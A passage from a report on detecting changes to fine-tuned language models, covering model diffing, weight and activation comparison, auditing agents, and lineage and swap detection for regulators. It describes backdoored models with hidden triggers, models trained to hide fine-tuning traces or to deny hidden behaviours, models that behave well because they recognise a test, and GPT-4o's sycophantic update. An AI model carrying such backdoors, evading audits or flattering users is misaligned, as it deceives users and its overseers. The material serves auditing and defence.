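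A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Artificial scenarios can be easy to spot, and a well-known public test set may have been in the model's training data. If both versions recognise the test equally well, both may score too well, but comparing them can still reveal some changes. The comparison fails if fine-tuning has changed only the model's behaviour outside tests. Larkfield can make its test harder to recognise by placing harmful requests in the middle of realistic customer conversations and connecting the assistant to a copy of the refund system. It can also review a sample of real conversations after launch.

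### Looking for changes nobody thought to test

A company can also compare two models' answers without deciding in advance what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The researchers then checked these summaries on 500 new prompts, counting how often each one applied and how often it had the two models the right way round.

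The first experiment tested a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method detected that the model gave harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of 500, but when it applied, it always identified the right model. The method also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a change that customers would have noticed immediately but that a company would have missed if it only counted refusals.

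The second experiment was less successful. The fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B assumed that the user was a woman, but the comparison showed only that its answers had become shorter and less accurate. Kempf and colleagues looked more closely and found that the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to their prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it. Larkfield could improve its chances of detecting such a change by adding questions from its own customers to the prompts.

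The same method works when a supplier updates a model that a company has not modified. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. An integrator whose app cannot display tables would want to know this before switching.

### Comparing activations

Some changes that rarely appear in answers can still be visible inside the model. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text to a base model and its fine-tuned version. For each of the first five positions *j* in the text, they calculated

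*δ*(*j*) = average of [*h*(fine-tuned, *j*) − *h*(base, *j*)]

where *h* stands for the activations in the middle layer.

The result is a list of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so the researchers translated it in two ways. They used the model itself to find the words closest to *δ*, and they added a multiple of *δ* to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method found words including "Culinary". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

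They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. All 33 models had unusual training to discover, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

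The main weakness is that the changes to these models were easy to detect. Their training examples nearly all shared one theme, and the models seem to have overfitted to it. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the agent's average grade below the level for identifying the general aim. Training for a particular field left a weaker trace than single-theme training did, and broad training in how to chat left little or no trace.

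Larkfield's 50,000 conversations share a theme, so the method might well work on its model. But it would probably produce words like "refund" and "kettle", and Larkfield already knows what it trained on. The method would be more useful if it also produced unexpected words, such as ones related to lying to customers. It would also help a company that buys a fine-tuned model without seeing the training data.

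*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that worked better with mixed training data. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Diff Mining subtracts the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's at many points in ordinary web text. It lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each point, and counts how often each token made the list. The model doesn't have to write any of these tokens, so the method can reveal a tendency too weak to appear in its answers.

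Kocher and colleagues tried mixtures with up to twice as much unrelated text as training text, and Diff Mining found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every ratio. It can also group the words by the contexts in which their scores rise. For a model trained on both baking and programming, one group was about cakes, another was about code, and a third consisted of fragments in capital letters, left over from headings in the training documents. In models with many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Diff Mining requires the score of every token but not activations, so an API that returns only text is not enough.

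### Comparing weights

The weights can be compared without running either model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and break each difference into simple parts:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base) = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a pattern that the changed layer responds to, each *u* is the direction in which the layer then pushes the model's activations, and each *σ* is the strength of the push. The researchers keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They record how closely the activations line up with each direction during normal use, and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

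Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In seven of nine setups, the method flagged more than 99% of the answers to prompts with the trigger. In the other two, it flagged 93% and 67%. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of normal conversations in all nine. The paper's text gives the detection range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan think the method did badly in that setup because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the normal conversations. It did much better when they used other words.

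Larkfield has an advantage because it trained LoRA adapters. At rank 16, an adapter can change each matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so Larkfield could examine all of them. But monitoring them takes a lot of data, because the guaranteed upper limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly twice the number of directions divided by the number of normal samples. A model with 80 layers would have 2,560 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 512,000 samples, or more than four years of Larkfield's refund requests. Public conversations could supply the rest, and the actual rate may be lower than the guarantee, but monitoring every direction would still be a big project for a shop.

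Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to examine popular chat models, by reading the conversations that lined up with each direction most and least. This suggested that Qwen 2.5's training had emphasised emoji unusually heavily. In a separate test, the model used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1. The approach can find only behaviours that occur in the sample of conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody uses.

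### The methods side by side

Until recently, each of these methods was tested on different models and scored differently, so nobody could say which worked best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested them all on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version mentioned whales when given a trigger, one mentioned them whenever the prompt was about classical music, and another stopped refusing harmful requests. Each method produced ranked lists of words and was scored by the position of a word that described the hidden behaviour.

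The best single method was an improved comparison of weights, which translates each direction into words while accounting for how the model's later layers affect it. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a relevant word among the top ten out of more than 72,000. Diff Mining did about as well on the ordinary backdoors. For the first whale model, Diff Mining's list began with "whale", followed by several unrelated words and fragments starting with "wh", such as "whisper" and "whipped".

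Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions of the models to hide traces of their fine-tuning when processing ordinary text. In Diff Mining's list for the whale model, the best relevant word fell from first place to 8,582nd, and the comparison of activations failed too. The improved comparison of weights still worked, but a different disguise defeated it but not the other two methods, so no single method resisted both disguises. This matters most to a company that gets its model from someone it does not trust, and less to Larkfield, which does its own fine-tuning.

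Their control models are more relevant to Larkfield. For each backdoored model, they trained a second copy on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The whale words ranked low in the controls' lists, as they should. But words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high both for the model that stopped refusing and for its control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. The words showed that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened them. If Larkfield found such words at the top of its list, it would have good reason to rerun its harmful requests, which would give a clearer answer.

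The ranks also make the methods look easier to use than they are. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor has to read the whole list and guess which words matter.

### Watching for a known trait

If a company knows which trait it is worried about, it can measure that trait directly. A persona vector is the model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, minus its average activations when it does not. If fine-tuning moves the activations along this vector, the model has probably become more inclined to flatter. Researchers at Anthropic studied persona vectors in 2025, and Minder and colleagues cite that work for ways to control a model's character during fine-tuning. Researchers at OpenAI looked for persona features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. Minder and colleagues cite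 this work as evidence that persona features can control emergent misalignment.

A persona vector for flattery won't reveal a new tendency to lie. To set an alarm level, a company would also have to measure how far several harmless fine-tunes move the model along the same vector. Broader monitoring may be possible, since Gulati and Raval found that ten directions captured 60–70% of the variation in a misaligned model's activations. But they analysed the fine-tuned model's activations on their own, and a healthy model's activations might also vary mostly along a few directions.

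It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from fine-tuning or from the new text that researchers used for the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers continue training the autoencoder on the base model with the new data, then on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new data. Only features that appear exclusively in the last setting are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

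The comparison tool can show differences that don't exist in the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a toy model in which researchers knew which factors two models shared. A tool with 1,024 slots for 700 factors reproduced a pattern that could have been mistaken for a real difference between models. With 4,096 slots for 450 factors, the pattern disappeared. Few retailers could run such checks, so feature comparisons are better left to original developers and specialist auditors.

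### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model by questioning it, forming a theory and testing the theory with more questions. Unlike a fixed test, it can follow up on a strange answer.

Egler and colleagues built an agent for companies that offer fine-tuning through an API. The agent can read the customer's training data, question the models from before and after fine-tuning, and run HEx-PHI on the fine-tuned one. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight deliberately harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each. These are the shares of audits of harmful fine-tunes that raised an alarm, with the alarm level set so that about 1% of audits of harmless ones did too:

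| What the agent could use | Detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| HEx-PHI alone | 19.4% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Training data alone | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Every tool, including HEx-PHI adapted to the training data | 56.2% |

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, all from the same five models. The rate in normal use could easily be several times higher.

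Even an actual false-alarm rate of 1% would cause problems for a large service. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The best version of the agent would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in 19 alarms would be real. A developer could use the alarms to choose jobs for closer inspection, but it could not fairly block every customer the agent flagged.

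Some of these false alarms would be useful to Larkfield. One of the "harmless" models had been trained on Alpaca, and the agent got it to list ways to destroy property, a request that the base model refused. Egler and colleagues count a high score for this model as an error because nobody meant any harm, but a company looking for accidental damage would want to know about it. Subtle damage is still difficult to detect, because a determined agent can sometimes get harmful answers from an undamaged model too. The agent should try the same questions on the base model before attributing the answers to the fine-tuning.

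An audit that used only the training data and queries to both models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tune cost $120. Running ten such audits and having another agent review them raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 50.7%, again with a 1% false alarm rate. The ten audits and the review should still cost much less than the fine-tuning did.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the harder job of identifying a model's hidden behaviour without seeing its training data. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as Larkfield's model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained to deny it when asked. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

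With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any of them. Sometimes the agent ignored good evidence from a tool or failed to see what it meant.

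Since every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. With ten guesses per model, it would presumably produce many false positives. A company should check each guess with a paired test. If an agent reports that Larkfield's assistant flatters customers, Larkfield can write 200 prompts that invite flattery and count how often each version does so.

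### What each method demands of a small firm

The methods differ a lot in the access and skills they require.

| Method | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuning through an API | What a small firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Yes | Yes, while the base model is available | A test set, a judge, and a day or two of someone's time |
| Open-ended comparison of answers | Yes | Yes, while the base model is available | A few thousand model calls and someone to check the findings |
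| Auditing agent | Yes | Yes | From about $1 per audit, and someone to check the report |
| Diff Mining | Yes | Only if the API returns every token's score | Both models, some programming, and someone to interpret the word lists |
| Comparison of activations | Yes | Only the original developer can do it | An engineer who can record activations from both models |
| Comparison of weights | Yes | Only the original developer can do it | An engineer and, for monitoring, a large sample of normal conversations |
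| Persona vectors | Yes | Only the original developer can do it | An engineer, examples of each trait, and several harmless fine-tunes for comparison |

Larkfield can reasonably be expected to use the first three methods. It could run the paired test after every change, and add an open-ended comparison and a few audits whenever it retrains the model. If it found something it could not explain, it could pay a specialist to compare the weights or activations.

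A company that fine-tunes through an API can do almost as much itself, but it should run its full test set on the base model several times and save the answers before the supplier retires that model. Once the model is retired, the company can still test later versions on the same items, but it can't get the base model's answers to new questions, so it should save answers to many more items than it needs at first.

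## How outsiders can detect a modified model

A regulator checking Larkfield's assistant can usually only type messages and read the replies, as a customer would. It may want to know whether the model has changed since the last inspection, which base model it came from, or whether it now behaves worse. These questions need different tests, and the answer to one often reveals little about the others.

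### Comparing two sets of answers

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks to see how its behaviour had changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the versions were already publicly known to be different. A later project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because this cost $5 a day.

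Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference, *P*, and to the service, *Q*. The reference can be the published weights of an open model, or answers that the tester saved from the same service earlier. The distance between the two sets is their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

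Here *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over many such pairs. The kernel *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple string kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σ **1**{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

If each word is one token, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1985" match at three positions. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the same model had produced all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

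A permutation test shows whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce. The tester pools the answers from both sources, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance for each split. If only eight of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the tester can conclude that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tested quantised or watermarked versions of five models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Quantised models are stored at lower precision to save money, and watermarked models have a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words. The test's median statistical power (the probability that it flags a real difference) was 77.4%, so it would typically miss such a change more than one time in five.

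The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had trained on 1,000 examples for one pass. It worked even when the training data was code and the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles, so an outsider does not need to guess what data a company used.

In summer 2024, researchers audited 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although outsiders can't tell from the distance what Perplexity had done to it.

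### Cheaper ways to notice a change

A regulator would have to repeat such a test often to catch a change soon after it happens. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team estimate that running it every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Their own method costs $0.14 because it reads the probabilities behind a single token.

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x" several times, averages the log probability of each token that appears, and compares these averages with earlier ones:

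*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ(earlier) − *a*ᵢ(now)|

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i*. A permutation test again shows whether the difference could be due to chance. The prompt can be almost anything, since fine-tuning usually shifts these numbers slightly even for unrelated text.

Researchers tried three detection methods on 290 modified versions of five open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a modified model scores higher than an unmodified one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

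| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Many of these alterations were tiny, and some were a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which moved the weights of one small model hundreds to thousands of times less than full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Larkfield's adapter would probably be easier to detect, because it trained on 50,000 conversations and the longest runs in this experiment used 512. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

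*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical variations make it switch between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

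The test collects three answers to each of five such prompts. An unchanged model that is equally likely to choose either of two tokens would give the same answer all three times on a given prompt 25% of the time, but would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. On a similar set of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same price, a version of model equality testing reached 0.61.

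Log probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 commercial endpoints in a little over four months, and 34 of those changes were to open-weight models. The text-only method found eight suspected changes on 53 commercial endpoints in 23 days. The log probability team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so it is unclear how many of the suspected changes were real.

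### Providers that swap the model

A reseller can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that many simple checks miss this. Software trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantised version was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is little better, because a system prompt can make it give a different name.

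A modified model is harder to detect when the provider uses it for only some requests. When a quantised model answered 20% of the requests, model equality testing flagged the service no more often than chance would. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that log probabilities are the strongest evidence available from software, but the auditor needs the genuine weights for comparison, and the provider can stop returning the log probabilities.

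A newer test seems to detect complete swaps very well. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ even between members of the same family. An audit collects 50 answers to each of five prompts and compares them with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. For four current models that the researchers examined closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. When half the requests were diverted, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points.

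*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial services that resell access to leading models. It tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a tool that matches answers to the closest model in its reference set, and 11 failed the identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini answered more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

The researchers measured error rates on endpoints they had set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of swaps, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At LLMmap's rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 flags. But LLMmap's designers wanted it to ignore small changes to a model, so it is unsuitable for detecting an ordinary fine-tune.

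Special hardware could give firmer proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial, it reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3%. The provider has to install it and agree to issue the certificates, and the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Which base model a product comes from

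Before applying the EU's one-third threshold, a regulator has to know that a product has a base model. A user identified Composer 2's base model from a name left in its traffic, but a company can easily remove such a clue. Lineage tests look for evidence that is harder to remove.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare only outputs. They send the suspected parent and the suspected descendant many short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and calculate the share on which both produce the same next token:

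μ = (1/*T*) Σ **1**{*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)}

Here *f* is the suspected parent, *g* is the suspected descendant, and *T* is the number of prompts. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the researchers calculate the same share for control models. The test requires the parent's lead over every control to be statistically significant. If Larkfield's model agreed with the suspected parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with each control on at most 450, that would be strong evidence of descent.

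On more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the parent-descendant pairs the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. The models had at most four billion parameters, so the rates might differ for a model of Larkfield's size. The test can also give wrong results if the controls are poorly chosen, or if two unrelated models agree unusually often because they were trained on similar data.

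Heavy further training can erase a modified model's resemblance to its base model, causing the test to miss the connection. This is a problem for regulators because the companies most likely to exceed a compute threshold may also have the models that are hardest to trace. A positive result would not show how much compute the company used, but it would give the regulator a reason to ask.

The original developer is in a better position to investigate. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that uses the parent model's scores for every possible next token but needs only text from the suspect model. The test assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it.

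Weights give much stronger evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one of the models was trained on many more tokens.

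*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how different changes affect another weight-based score, which is near 1 for descendants and near 0 for unrelated models. On GPT-2, an old and small model, the score stayed at 0.996 or higher after LoRA or quantisation, and at 0.855 or higher after full fine-tuning or pruning (removing some of the weights). Other methods are more fragile. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that aggressive pruning defeated some earlier weight-based fingerprints, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that after continued training on new text, existing methods largely tracked how similar the models' training data was instead of whether one model descended from another.

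Distillation leaves no trace of this kind. In *Training Leaves Traces*, a distilled model scored only about 0.002, although it had learned to agree with its teacher more often. A weight test can therefore establish that Larkfield started from a particular download, but not that a company copied another model's behaviour by training on its answers.

### Why a difference is not evidence of harm

Most of these tests react to any difference, including harmless ones. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of four models and ran their audit again. When they asked DeepSeek Flash for direct answers, lower-case answers or a particular data format, the audit flagged it at least 99% of the time, although the model itself had not changed. Larkfield's system prompt alone might well trigger a flag.

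A regulator would learn very little by comparing Larkfield's finished assistant with the bare base model, since Larkfield openly changed the prompt, the documents and the weights. Comparing the assistant's current answers with those from the last inspection would make more sense. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with the same problem for resellers by counting several ways of running a model as legitimate. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, but the auditor needs the model's weights.

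The size of a difference is also a weak guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, the distance between the services' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Zhang and colleagues found cases where a model's identity was a poor guide to its performance. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.9% on a set of science questions, close to the genuine model's 44.6%. A regulator that checked only identity would have flagged the apparent substitute but missed Gemini's much larger drop in accuracy, at least on these questions.

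The resellers' models also scored as safer than the official versions in some tests and less safe in others. Under one attack that disguises harmful requests, the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had harmfulness scores of about 0.67, against 0.90 for the official one. Under another attack, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, against 0.02 for the official version. Detecting a change therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe, because the change may have made it safer and the original may already have been dangerous.

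Outsiders have to test a model's behaviour to find out whether it has become worse. They can run a paired test on Larkfield's public assistant and the downloaded base model. This tests the whole product, including its documents and system prompt, so if the assistant answers more of the harmful requests, the regulator still cannot attribute the increase to fine-tuning. To do that, it would need access to the fine-tuned model without the documents and system prompt.

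For products that use tools, *AgentProv* (2026) applies maximum mean discrepancy to the tools an agent chooses. Its distance measure depends on the squared differences between how often two agents choose each tool in a set of prepared situations. This comparison could reveal that Larkfield's assistant had begun choosing the refund tool more often, but someone would still have to check whether the customers were entitled to refunds.

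### When the original developer changes the model

A product's behaviour can also change because a company further up the supply chain changes the underlying model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

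The model's lineage had not changed in a way that a lineage test would detect. A change detector might have raised an alarm on the first day, but showing that the model had become sycophantic would have required a paired test for flattery.

An update like this reaches every product that uses the updated version, even if the companies behind those products do nothing, but it may not reach every product built on a model of the same name. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT used a custom GPT-4o that had received five major updates since its launch, and OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT, not the versions it offered to other companies. Many APIs let customers choose a fixed version to avoid unexpected changes. When the log probability researchers later tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints, they detected no changes.

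A fixed name does not always guarantee the same model, though. The text-only monitor flagged a change at Together AI, which hosts open models, and the company's public changelog confirmed it. On 29 January 2026, requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 began going to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. An integrator that had tested its product on the old model was now selling an untested product, even if it had not changed its own code. Larkfield avoids this risk by running its own copy of the weights.

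Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin and Lalanne's team. A downstream company that depends on someone else's servers should therefore regularly repeat a short behavioural test rather than wait for the provider to announce a new version.

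### What a regulator could prove

The tests differ in the access they require and in the conclusions they support.

| Test | Access needed | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text from the service and from a trusted reference | The answers differ by more than chance, for an unknown reason |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities from the service, now and earlier | The model or the way it runs changed at about a certain time |
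| Tied prompts | Text at temperature zero, now and earlier | Much the same, where the service has suitable prompts |
| Choice fingerprints | 250 short answers, and stored answers from known models | Which known model fits best, if the settings are comparable |
| Lineage from outputs | Next tokens from both models and from several controls | Probable descent, but not the amount of further training |
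| Lineage from weights | The weights of both models | Strong evidence of shared ancestry, but not of distillation |
| Behavioural test | Text from the product, and from the base model for comparison | Whether the product gives worse answers to the requests tested |
| Trusted hardware | The provider's cooperation and suitable chips | Which weights produced the answers |

A regulator could monitor many services with one of the cheap change detectors and repeat its behavioural tests whenever the detector found a change. It would also need to run those tests at other times, because a product can be harmful without having changed. If the tests revealed a serious problem, the regulator would have grounds to demand the weights, the system prompt and the company's own test results. Without the power to demand them, it could often show that a product was unsafe but not who had made it unsafe.

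## What modifying companies test and disclose

Most companies that build on someone else's model publish little or nothing about its safety. They may still test their products thoroughly, but customers, regulators and the next company to build on the model can't check results they can't see. Regulators would have less need to demand test results if companies published them.

### Documentation on Hugging Face

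*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest survey of modified models. It collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared each model with its parent, which it identified from the labels that uploaders attach. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations.

About two-thirds of all the models had a model card, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. When a parent model and its direct descendant both had cards, the descendant's card was on average about half as long. Around 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the training software generated at least part of the text.

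These figures measure documentation, and a short card can still contain a good test result. Many of the uploaders are probably hobbyists, and a company like Larkfield would have no reason to upload its customer-service model. The survey is most informative about what a company can expect when it downloads a model that someone else has modified, which is usually less information than the original developer gave.

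Restrictions on use also sometimes disappear. Parent and descendant had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the descendant's was usually more permissive. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the licence. When descendants of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which prohibits particular uses. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may breach the original agreement. An original developer that relies on its licence to control what customers do therefore can't assume that the customers' customers have seen it.

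Derived models also have fewer listed languages than their parents, often only English. A model fine-tuned in English may still retain its other languages, so a company that tests only the listed language could miss damage in the others. *Lost in Refusal* measured such damage in answers to Korean requests.

### What companies publish about their agents

For larger companies, the best source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025 and either attracted a lot of public interest or came from a prominent or valuable company. The team searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, then gave the company four weeks to correct the entry. Companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

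| What the company had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card (a detailed test report) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four system cards cover OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All three companies train their own models. Most of the other agents run on these companies' models, but no firm that built an agent on another developer's model had published a system card for it.

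The index counts only information about the agent, so a company that relies on Anthropic's tests of Claude gets no credit for them. Testing the agent itself matters because a model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it when it has tools, as Gupta and colleagues found.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, shows how a company can test without disclosing much. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. According to Staufer and colleagues, a security firm carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot also holds certificates for data security and privacy. These measures are useful for protecting customers' data, but they don't show whether the agents give customers dangerous advice.

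This emphasis on security was typical of the 13 agents made for business customers. Information was missing for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Many of these platforms let customers build their own agents and leave them much of the responsibility for safeguards. A customer might reasonably assume that the company providing the platform has tested the agent, when that company expects the customer to do it.

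Since the index covers prominent products, it cannot show what small companies do. They probably publish even less, because fewer people ask them to.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can reveal some of the testing that companies keep private. LangChain, which sells software for building and testing agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people for its *State of Agent Engineering* (2025). About 52% said their organisation tested its agents on fixed sets of examples, and 89% had some way of recording what the agents did. Testing therefore appears to be much more common than publishing the results, although many companies seem to monitor their agents without having tested them systematically first.

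Both figures may be too high for companies in general. People who answer a survey from a testing company are likely to be more interested in testing than most. The questions were also about evaluation in general, so a company that checks whether its agent books the right flight could truthfully say it runs evaluations. More than half of the respondents' organisations did no fine-tuning, so the survey describes integrators better than modifiers.

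The most useful new evidence would be a survey asking companies that fine-tune models whether they measured refusals before and after training. Nobody seems to have published one. It would be cheap to run, and even a few dozen honest interviews would be better evidence than another count of model cards.

### What they inherit

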